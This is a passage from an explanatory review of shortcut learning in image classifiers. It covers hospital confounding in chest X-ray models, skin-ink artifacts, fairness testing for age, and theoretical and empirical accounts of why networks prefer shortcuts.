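| Nine-tenths of the shape removed | 1 + 15 = 16 | 64% |
| Six-tenths of the texture removed | 10 + 6 = 16 | 64% |
| Six-tenths of the shape removed | 4 + 15 = 19 | 76% |

In a conflict image, the texture's label scores 15 and the shape's label scores 10. The network chooses the texture's label for 60% of the images and some third label for the rest, so its shape bias is 0%. Researchers would find that losing shape did more harm if they removed half of the texture and nine-tenths of the shape, but that losing texture did more harm if they removed six-tenths of each.

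The conflict result also makes this network look much more one-sided than it is. The network never chooses the shape's label over the texture's, but shape contributes two-fifths of its score on an ordinary photograph, and the network would still be right 40% of the time without any texture.

Real networks do not add up two separate quantities, and shape and texture overlap in ways the example ignores. The example shows only that the published results can all be true of one network. To find out whether they are, researchers would need to run all three tests on the same trained networks, using the same photographs and one definition of where texture ends and local shape begins.

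## Medical images from other hospitals

Medical images are the best case for blaming a classifier's failures on dataset bias. The suspected fault is easier to describe than a preference for texture or shape. Hospitals use different machines and treat different patients, so a network that can tell where an X-ray was taken can guess how likely the patient is to be ill. Researchers have also altered the training data and observed how the results changed.

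### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the same type of neural network on X-rays from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both. They measured each network's performance by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than one without. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect network.

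| Training X-rays | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

On Mount Sinai's X-rays, the network trained at NIH did clearly worse than the one trained at Mount Sinai. On NIH's X-rays, the Mount Sinai network did worse, though the gap was smaller. Harder test images can't explain these gaps, because both networks in each comparison were tested on the same images. Different labels might explain some of the difference, since Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two used.

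The network trained on both hospitals' X-rays scored 0.931 on new X-rays pooled from those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its scores within Mount Sinai and within NIH were only 0.805 and 0.733, so it did at least as well in Indiana as at either hospital it had trained on. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 therefore doesn't show that the network was worse at recognising pneumonia in Indiana. The Indiana score is imprecise, however, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

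The 0.931 is high because the test pooled X-rays from two hospitals with different rates of positives, about 34% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. The published results imply roughly this mix of pairs in the pooled test.

| X-ray with pneumonia | X-ray without pneumonia | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.7% | Not reported |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.2% | 80.5% |
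| NIH | NIH | 6.5% | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.6% | Not reported |

Suppose the network ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. It would get all the pairs in the top row right and all those in the bottom row wrong, and its pooled score would be

0.737 × 1 + 0.182 × 0.805 + 0.065 × 0.733 + 0.016 × 0 = 0.931

Zech and colleagues reported this score, and also found that ranking X-rays by hospital alone, without looking at the images, gives 0.861. The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 is therefore good evidence that the pooled score was inflated, but not that the network recognised pneumonia less well in Indiana.

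The network could easily have identified the hospital. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to do only that, it was right for 99.95% of NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and its style differed between hospitals. But the token wasn't necessary, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

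Training at a single hospital would not necessarily solve the problem. A network could also distinguish images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its inpatient wards with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

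### Changing the disease rates

As with the object datasets, a network that can identify an image's source doesn't necessarily use it to answer a different question. To test this, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every set, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

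| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the disease rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it had trained on. The more the rates differed, the better it did at those hospitals, but it did no better in Indiana. The network's design and the number of patients stayed the same, so the difference in rates caused the gap. This is much stronger evidence for dataset bias than a single fall in accuracy.

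It is less certain that the uneven rates made the network worse in Indiana. All four scores are below the balanced set's 0.732, and the more extreme split gave the lower score in each direction, as expected. But with only 39 cases of pneumonia, the margins of error overlap considerably. The 95% interval is 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced set and 0.552 to 0.730 for the set in the last row. Zech and colleagues tested whether each network did worse in Indiana than at its own hospitals, not whether it did worse there than the balanced network.

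### COVID-19 and the perfect shortcut

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Often, all the positive X-rays came from one collection and all the negative ones from another. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) calls this "worst-case confounding", because a network can get every answer right by recognising which collection an X-ray came from.

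In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated this situation. In Dataset I, the COVID-positive X-rays came from an online repository of 408 images, mostly cropped from scientific publications, and nearly all the negative ones came from NIH. Dataset II, which was meant to be better matched, took both kinds of X-ray from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

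| Training data | AUC on the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

DeGrave and colleagues say the network lost half its performance in the first drop. This is about right if performance means the amount by which the AUC exceeds 0.5, which fell from 0.492 to 0.26. The Allen School's statement that accuracy fell by half is less precise, because half the original AUC of 0.992 would be no better than guessing.

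The fall could have had other causes. X-rays in publications probably show clear signs of disease, whereas the Valencia X-rays were labelled using laboratory tests, and an infected patient's lungs may look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Valencia X-rays, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. Networks trained on the relabelled X-rays scored 0.973 on Dataset II and 0.74 on Dataset I. The gap shrank from about 0.30 to 0.23, so the labels may explain a little of it, but scores varied enough between training runs that the change could be due to chance. Simpler networks also had a similar drop in score.

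To find out what the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, a type of heatmap. Some highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the left–right markers, the corners of the image or the diaphragm. A later section covers the limits of such maps.

They also trained a pair of image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but often also added or removed markers and altered the edges of the image. The classifiers usually assigned the altered X-rays to the new class. This shows that the changes included something the classifiers used, but not whether it was the lungs or the markers.

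Editing one feature at a time gives clearer evidence. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between one COVID-positive X-ray and one negative X-ray. The network's log odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the estimated probability from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size almost always had much less effect.

The markers did not fully determine the output, though. The positive X-ray's output fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a 99% probability of COVID-19. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in positive X-rays, raised the output from −11.24 to −4.77, which is still below 1%. These edits show that irrelevant features affected the networks, but a few examples are not enough to establish how many of the errors in the other dataset came from those features.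 Researchers have since started to automate this kind of editing with models such as *RoentMod* (2026), which alters chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts in other networks.

### Better-matched data and external tests

The positive and negative images in Dataset II came from the same region but still from two separate collections, made at different times, so collection and disease remained perfectly linked. The negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several. The X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back in 58% of the positive images, compared with 5% of the negative ones. The result for Dataset II therefore does not show that better data are no help. A better test would take both positive and negative images from every hospital, as DeGrave and Janizek recommend in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays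 are not suitable*. Janizek says there that better data had a "very sizable impact", while changing the network's design had little.

Other work suggests that the way a dataset is assembled matters. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports that differences in sharpness and contrast could reveal the label in COVIDx, a dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three was the Valencia collection, the source of DeGrave and colleagues' positive X-rays, so a dataset can pass such a test and still create a shortcut when combined with another. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) similarly states that more data do not necessarily reduce shortcut learning, but less biased data can.

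DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a network can do well at a new hospital by using a shortcut that works there too. For instance, if men are more likely to test positive at both hospitals, a network that recognises a patient's sex can use it to predict more accurately at both. They conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their networks' performance, since half of that performance disappeared on the other dataset and shortcuts might explain some of the rest.

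This calculation assumes that shortcuts either raise the score on the other dataset or leave it unchanged, but they can also lower it. In Dataset I, front-to-back images were somewhat less common among the positive X-rays than among the negative ones, while in Dataset II they were much more common among the positives. A network that learned this link from Dataset I would find it reversed in Dataset II, and its score of 0.76 would then understate what it had learned about lungs. An external score alone therefore doesn't measure how much of a network's performance comes from the disease.

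### Beer, refried beans and knees

A network can also score above chance when there is no disease to find. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution, calls the accuracy surprising in *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, but *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) calls it moderate, which seems fairer.

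Differences between clinics could produce such scores. Suppose the X-rays come equally from two clinics, and 30% of patients avoid beans at one and 60% at the other. A network that recognises only the clinic will have an AUC of 0.65, without using any information about knees. An earlier conference paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), had identified the clinic as a possible shortcut in these X-rays, because patients and their outcomes differed between clinics. Dartmouth Health reports that removing such clues was only marginally successful, because the networks then learned others. They could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

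Some of the clues may come from the patients themselves rather than from the way the X-rays were collected. A knee X-ray probably contains information about a person's age, sex and weight, which are related to beer drinking outside the dataset too. A network that used this information would not be exploiting dataset bias, even though it would not be detecting beer.

The experiment is a warning for research that looks for new medical information in images. Readers don't believe that eating beans leaves a mark on the knee, so they look for another explanation. If the same network had predicted future knee pain with an AUC of 0.73, many of them would probably have accepted that it had found an early sign of disease.

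### Ink on the skin

Surgeons often mark a suspicious patch of skin with violet ink. Winkler, Fink and Toberer (2019), in *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images*, examined how such marks affect a network with European certification as a medical device, using images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. The ink raised the network's melanoma scores, so the network mistook more harmless moles for melanomas. Heatmaps linked these mistakes to the ink.

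The training images may have more marks around melanomas because doctors mark melanomas more often in ordinary practice, rather than because the sample was biased. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* (2021) mentions that doctors may outline the more suspicious-looking lesions. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 lesions are melanomas and the rest are harmless moles, and that doctors mark 60% of the melanomas and 20% of the moles. They would mark 60 melanomas and 180 moles, so a marked lesion would have a 25% chance of being a melanoma, and an unmarked one about a 5% chance. Even a network trained on a fair sample of these images should therefore give marked lesions a higher score.

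Such a network would still be a poor diagnostic tool, because its output would partly reflect the doctor's own suspicion. It would also fail at a clinic that marked every lesion before photographing it. The fault would lie in the choice of task, since the developers wanted a second opinion but trained the network on images that already showed the doctor's opinion. To show dataset bias, researchers would have to compare the marking rates for melanomas and moles in the training images with the rates in the clinics that will use the network. Branwen's list includes skin-cancer photographs with rulers, which raise the same question because doctors may be more likely to measure a lesion that worries them.

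The network might also have reacted to the ink without having learned anything about marks. Bluish colours can be a sign of melanoma, and a network that had rarely trained on inked skin might mistake the ink for such a sign. The headline of Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) recommends keeping marked images out of training. This would help if the network had learned to associate ink with melanoma, but not if ink was unfamiliar to it.

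Zech and colleagues give a similar example involving a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse, because the tube is easier to see. Testing the network at another hospital might not reveal this problem, because doctors there use the same treatment. But the network could miss patients in an emergency department who do not have a tube yet, and these patients most need a diagnosis.

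### Varying how strongly a network encodes age

Age is a harder case than ink because it can be both a shortcut and a real risk factor. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues developed a method for such cases in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023). They define shortcuts more narrowly than most researchers do, counting the effect of an attribute such as age only if it makes a network less fair without making it considerably more accurate.

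To measure how much networks trained to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on chest X-rays encoded about age, they froze each network and trained a simple predictor of age on its internal numbers. The predictions were off by an average of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age every time and 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to predict age.

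Brown and colleagues then trained 125 networks with two outputs, one for effusion and one for age. During training, each output produces corrections to the part of the network that both share. They multiplied the corrections from the age output by a positive number to make the network encode age more strongly, or by a negative number to make it encode age less strongly.

For each network, they fitted one curve to show how the chance of detecting a real effusion changed with age, and another for the chance of a false alarm. If β₁ and β₂ are the slopes of these curves, the unfairness score is

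s = (|β₁| + |β₂|) / 2

A score of 0 means no steady change with age, and a score of 0.02 means a change of about 22% per decade of life. If the network uses age as a shortcut, unfairness should rise as the network encodes age more strongly.

Brown and colleagues tried this on the original data, where patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without. They also removed some X-rays to make a biased version with an 11-year age gap and a balanced version with almost none. In this table, a negative correlation means networks that were worse at predicting age tended to be fairer.

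| Training data | Correlation between error in predicting age and unfairness |
|---|---|
| Biased | −0.67 |
| Original | −0.22 |
| Balanced | 0.12 (not significant) |

The method therefore detected a strong shortcut where the researchers had created one, and none where they had removed the link. It also showed that a network can encode age without misusing it. Among networks that could predict age to within about nine years, the unfairness score averaged 0.0016 after training on the balanced data and 0.0384 after training on the biased data. Balancing the data did not reduce overall accuracy. In another test, the method found that networks detecting an enlarged heart used race as a shortcut, and some of the alternative networks it produced were fairer and just as accurate.

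### What shortcut testing leaves open

The method helps rule out two rival explanations. A network may encode age without using it, in which case changing the encoding should not affect fairness. Or X-rays of older patients may be harder to read, in which case the gap between age groups should stay about the same however strongly the network encodes age.

But making a network encode less about age may also remove information that helps it detect effusion. On the original data, the networks that encoded age less were also less accurate overall, so a change in fairness could partly reflect this loss of accuracy. Brown and colleagues limited the problem by excluding networks with an AUC below 0.8.

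The method also doesn't show where the link between age and disease came from. The three-year difference in the original data could be specific to the hospital or true of effusion in general. The biased and balanced datasets are better evidence on this point, because the researchers changed the link themselves.

In their last example, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than patients with other skin conditions. The networks encoded age strongly and were much less likely to detect acne in older patients. But the correlation between error in predicting age and unfairness was not significant, so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. They suggested that acne may look different in older patients, or that the labels or images may be of lower quality.

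The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The correlation for acne was −0.18 (p = 0.07), close to the −0.22 (p = 0.02) that they counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data. Only the second is significant by the usual threshold, but with about 100 networks in each case, the gap between them is too small to show a real difference. The acne result does show that an unfair network, a strong link in the data and a strong encoding of age are not enough to establish a shortcut.

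This matters more as hospitals start to build many tools on the same large pretrained networks. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) introduces software for detecting shortcuts in the internal representations of such networks, and warns that these shortcuts can carry over to every tool built on them. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that developers would also have to test each tool separately, since one may misuse information about age that another ignores.

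## Why the same training data can produce different rules

In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues kept the network the same and changed how often each hospital's patients were ill, which is good evidence that data can create a shortcut. Researchers can also keep the data the same and change the training. If two training methods then produce different rules, the data can't fully explain either rule. Changes to cropping, colours and training time more than tripled one network's preference for shape over texture, and later work has found much larger effects.

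### A shortcut that is worse than the alternative

In a photograph of a bird, the bird's body determines the label, and the background adds no information for anyone who can see the body. The best rule for the training data would therefore ignore the background, but networks often don't learn that rule. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the usual explanation for a shortcut, that it helps a model predict the labels in its training data, is therefore often incomplete.

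To find out why, they simulated a very simple task. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and consists of 300 numbers:

x = (10z, y, δ₁, δ₂, …, δ₂₉₈)

The first number, the shortcut, depends on z, which equals the label 90% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The second number, the stable feature, is the label itself. The other 298 are random noise. A linear model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total, +1 or −1. It could get every example right using the second number alone.

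Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 of these examples and tested it on 1,000 more in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model labelled every training example correctly, but even after 50,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. It was correct about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it didn't.

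Those two figures imply an accuracy of about 84% on new examples of the original kind (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%), whereas the stable feature would have given 100%. The model had therefore learned a worse rule even for ordinary data, and a standard held-out test could have revealed that something was wrong.

### Margins and memorised exceptions

The explanation lies in how the training scores the model's answers. An example's margin, m, is the model's total multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the answer is right. Most classifiers train on the log-loss, which for two classes is

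loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

The training loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training continues to change the weights even after the model classifies every training example correctly. Earlier mathematical work had shown that when a linear model can classify its training data perfectly, its weights approach the direction of the *max-margin solution*. This solution is the set of weights with the lowest squared norm (the sum of the squares of all the weights) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

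The shortcut has an advantage under this rule because its number is ten times as large as the stable feature's. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut changes the total as much as a weight of 1 on the stable feature, but it adds 0.01 to the squared norm instead of 1. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for the exceptions, the examples in which it disagrees with the label, but a model can still classify them correctly by memorising their noise.

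Suppose only 3 of the 1,000 examples are exceptions. Using the stable feature alone takes a weight of 1, so the squared norm is 1. Putting a weight of 0.2 on the shortcut instead gives the other 997 examples a margin of 2 and the exceptions a margin of −2, so each exception needs another 3 from other features.

The 298 noise numbers in an exception form a pattern that is almost unique to it, and their squares add up to about 298. If the model adds 3/298 of that pattern to its weights (with the sign reversed when the label is −1), the exception's margin rises by 3. This adds (3/298)² × 298, or about 0.03, to the squared norm. For all three exceptions, the total is

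0.2² + 3 × 9/298 ≈ 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13

Random patterns overlap slightly, so the memorised patterns also change the margins of the other 997 examples. These changes have a standard deviation of about 0.3, and the largest reduction among the 997 would typically be a little over three standard deviations, so the lowest margin is still about 1. An unlucky draw would require larger weights and might raise the squared norm to 0.17. In both cases the squared norm is below 0.2, compared with 1 for the stable feature alone.

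The max-margin solution could still be a mixture. But if its squared norm is below 0.2, its weight on the stable feature must be below √0.2, or about 0.45, so that feature supplies less than half of the margin each example needs. For the 997 ordinary examples, the shortcut has to supply most of the rest. The memorised patterns don't help with new examples, so a model like the one above would get nearly all new exceptions wrong.

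This small version doesn't cover the actual simulation, which had about 100 exceptions. Memorising that many in the same way would require about 3, whereas using the stable feature would require only 1, so that model must have combined the shortcut, the stable feature and noise.

The first theorem of Puli and colleagues covers the general case. It assumes that fewer than a tenth of the examples are exceptions, that the shortcut's number is large enough and that there are enough noise numbers for each exception. Under these conditions, the max-margin solution almost always depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature, and it gets at most half of new exceptions right. This can happen even when there are more examples than weights, so the problem isn't limited to oversized models.

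The proof shows that the effect exists but doesn't help much in predicting when it will appear. Its constants would require more than 40 million dimensions for 1,000 examples with a single exception, while the simulation needed only 300. The number of dimensions does matter in practice, however. With 200 dimensions instead of 300, the model still gave the shortcut some weight, but its test accuracy was 100%.

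### Changing the loss

By the second theorem, a model that gives every training example the same margin can use only the stable feature if there are fewer dimensions than examples. Using the shortcut would raise the margins of most examples and lower those of the exceptions, and random noise has zero probability of cancelling this difference exactly for every example.

Puli and colleagues therefore designed or adapted four losses that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough. The simplest adds a penalty to the log-loss:

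loss = log(1 + e^(−m)) + λf(x)²

Here f(x) is the model's total and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the simulated data, models trained with the new losses reached 100% or nearly 100% accuracy in the reversed test. The usual remedy for memorisation, a penalty on large weights, only raised accuracy to about 50%, and strengthening it lowered accuracy. This penalty also applies to the large weight needed on the stable feature.

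They then trained ResNet-50 on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. Most birds in Waterbirds have a matching background. CelebA consists of celebrity photographs, and the task is to recognise blond hair, but very few of the blond people are men. The table shows accuracy on the group classified least accurately, such as blond men in CelebA.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 70.8% | 72.8% |
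| The four new losses | 75.9–80.5% | 79.4–82.8% |
| Ordinary loss, settings chosen without group labels | 69.1% | 57.5% |
| The four new losses, settings chosen without group labels | 74.5–78.7% | 70.3–76.7% |

All the new losses did better than the ordinary one with the same training photographs. But the improvement was moderate, and smaller than that from retraining the last layer on balanced images, which raised Waterbirds accuracy to over 90%. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the first figure for the ordinary loss on CelebA has a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

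More routine training choices mattered at least as much. Changing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) and the penalty on large weights shifted the CelebA accuracy of models trained with the ordinary loss by more than 20 points. A researcher who had tried only one of the worse settings might have attributed the whole problem to the photographs.

Margins are probably not the only cause. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks trained on clusters of examples, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut. They used squared error, which penalises margins that are too large as well as too small. In the simplest case, the weight that the network gives to the direction of cluster k has size

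w_k = π_k‖μ_k‖ / (s + π_k‖μ_k‖²)

Here π_k is the cluster's share of the examples, ‖μ_k‖ is its distance from the origin and s is the average variance within clusters. Suppose two clusters are both at distance 1, one with 45% of the examples and the other with 5%. If s is 0.5, their weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the larger cluster has about five times as much influence. If s is 0.001, both weights are close to 1. The preference for the majority therefore depends on how scattered the examples are within clusters.

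Lim and colleagues conclude that controlling the margin doesn't always remove a shortcut. This is compatible with the second theorem, because the simulated data of Puli and colleagues contain a number that exactly equals the label, while every feature in the clusters is noisy. Real images are closer to the clusters in this respect, since no pixel or simple combination of pixels equals the label "waterbird". That may be one reason the new losses worked perfectly in the simulation but only moderately well on photographs.

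### Fifty networks from one recipe

Even an identical training method can produce different rules, because training begins with random weights and shows the images in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined how much such choices matter. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do about equally well on ordinary held-out data but behave differently on other kinds of data.

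Early in an epidemic, for example, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which each infected person infects others and D is how many days they stay infectious. If β is 0.5 and D is 5, the growth rate is 0.3 per day. If β is 0.4 and D is 10, it is also 0.3. A program fitted to early case counts can't distinguish these two epidemics, but each infected person infects 2.5 others in the first and 4 in the second, so their peaks will be very different. The values the program settles on can depend on where its search starts.

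D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different random seeds. They also took BiT, a larger model pretrained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it 30 times with different random choices. They tested all the networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on heavily damaged versions of them, and on ObjectNet's photographs of household objects in unusual positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

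| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated images implies a gap of about 11 points between the best and worst of 50 networks, compared with about half a point on ordinary images. Networks that did slightly better on ordinary images did not reliably do better on damaged ones. A single network's score on pixelated images therefore partly reflects its random seed.

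Two ResNet-50s also disagreed on individual images, giving different answers for 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs. Some of the increase is expected, since networks that are usually wrong have many different wrong answers to choose from. But even on ordinary photographs, networks with the same accuracy had learned different mappings from images to labels.

In other cases, such as ObjectNet, the seed explains little. All 50 ResNet-50s did badly on it, and their scores differed by only a fraction of a point. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from *structural* failures, in which the training task itself conflicts with what people want from the model, and they would expect identically trained models to share structural failures. But models can also share failures that aren't structural. A failure common to all 50 networks could come from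 the data, or from the design and loss that they also share. For example, the linear model in the simulation above would learn the same shortcut from every starting point, because the log-loss leads to the same max-margin solution each time.

The medical results are similar to those for ImageNet but weaker. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, varying only the seed in the final stage of training. The networks' AUCs varied more on 287 images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on 3,712 ordinary test images, and the smaller number of images didn't easily explain this (p = 0.007). Two of the networks gave about equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities differed clearly on the fifth.

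They also trained ten networks to identify skin conditions and compared their accuracy on four skin types. Accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain for only one type (p = 0.03, with 798 images). With four tests, there is roughly a one in nine chance of getting at least one result that strong by luck. The results are still a warning for anyone comparing the fairness of hospitals' systems, because a system could look fairer when trained with one random seed than with another.

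### Predictive features and available ones

Different random seeds produce different networks, but some preferences among features recur in nearly all of them. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains these preferences using two properties of a feature: *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, and *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. The shortcut in the 300-number simulation was less predictive than the stable feature, but more available because its number was larger.

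They generated examples with two features, a core feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was usually less reliable. They then made the shortcut more available by multiplying it. Neither feature was perfect, so even the best possible classifier would make some use of both. The researchers therefore measured

shortcut bias = the model's reliance on the shortcut − the best classifier's reliance on it

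The researchers measured how much the model relied on each of two features by giving it 900 combinations of them and comparing its answers with those each feature alone would produce. Small neural networks relied more on the more available feature when both were equally predictive. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. For example, they over-relied on a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core feature. The bias increased as the researchers added layers.

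Hermann and colleagues found little bias in purely linear models. This seems to conflict with the simulation by Puli and colleagues, but the data differed. Hermann and colleagues added no noise that a model could use to memorise exceptions. Their two classes also overlapped, so no linear model could classify every example correctly, and the max-margin argument doesn't apply. Whether a linear model learns a shortcut therefore depends on more than how strongly the shortcut is correlated with the label.

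They also tried a version with images, each containing a circle and a square. The colour of each shape helped to predict the label, and they varied the shapes' sizes. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour was less predictive. This could help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object. Real backgrounds also differ from objects in other ways, such as having more uniform textures, so size may be only part of the reason.

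How a network is trained may also affect which rule it learns. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured handwritten digits, with colour as the shortcut. The networks learned colour before shape. They relied less on colour when each training update used a small batch of images, and more when the researchers added random noise to the images. The paper's mathematical explanation assumes that separate parts of the network already specialise in colour and shape, which may not be true of ordinary networks.

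### Classifiers that model the whole image

All the image classifiers above are *discriminative*, meaning that they learn the probability of a label given an image, p(y | x). A *generative* classifier learns the reverse, p(x | y), which is how probable an image is given its label. To classify a photograph, it works out how well each label would account for the photograph and applies Bayes' rule:

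p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y)

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) reported in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that generative classifiers rely less on shortcuts than discriminative classifiers trained on the same data. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. The classifier adds noise to a picture, tries to remove it once for each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the smallest error.

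The researchers trained every model from scratch, so differences in pretraining couldn't affect the comparison. The last column of this table shows accuracy on the worst group for two of the datasets. For Camelyon, a collection of tissue slides, it shows accuracy at a new hospital, and for the satellite photographs, accuracy on the worst region in later years.

| Dataset | Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
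|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Discriminative | 88.8% | 32.2% |
| Waterbirds | Generative | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | Discriminative | 92.4% | 50.5% |
| CelebA | Generative | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | Discriminative | 95.2% | 78.3% |
| Camelyon | Generative | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite photographs | Discriminative | 51.1% | 27.5% |
| Satellite photographs | Generative | 62.8% | 35.8% |

Li, Kumar and Pathak think this happens because a discriminative classifier can stop learning too early. Once it confidently labels most of the waterbirds by their watery backgrounds, those photographs hardly affect its weights any more. It can then fit the few exceptions by memorising them. A generative classifier has to account for the whole image, so it keeps learning about the bird. In measurements taken during training on a text task, typical examples soon stopped affecting the discriminative model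 but kept affecting the generative one, which fits this explanation.

Model size is a possible confounder, because the generative image model had 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 has 26 million. Larger ResNets did no better, but they were still much smaller than the generative model. The text task gives a cleaner comparison, since both kinds of classifier had the same design and size. There, the generative classifier had higher worst-group accuracy than the discriminative one (61.4% versus 35.7%) but lower ordinary accuracy (79.8% versus 91.4%).

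On Waterbirds and the satellite photographs, the generative classifiers showed the same relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy as the discriminative ones, so they may have done better after the shift only because they were better classifiers overall. The CelebA results are stronger evidence that the generative classifiers learned a different rule, because their ordinary accuracy was slightly lower but their worst-group accuracy was much higher. However, rebalancing the labels for a discriminative network worked nearly as well on CelebA, reaching 68.9% worst-group accuracy.

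Generative classifiers don't always do better, either. In a simulation much like the one with 300 numbers, a linear generative method gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples, while logistic regression (a linear model trained on the log-loss) needed thousands to stop relying on it. But when the stable feature was noisier, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data. The generative method favours features that vary little among examples with the same label. This helps if the stable feature is the most consistent one, but an artificial mark such as a copyright tag could easily vary less than the appearance of a horse.

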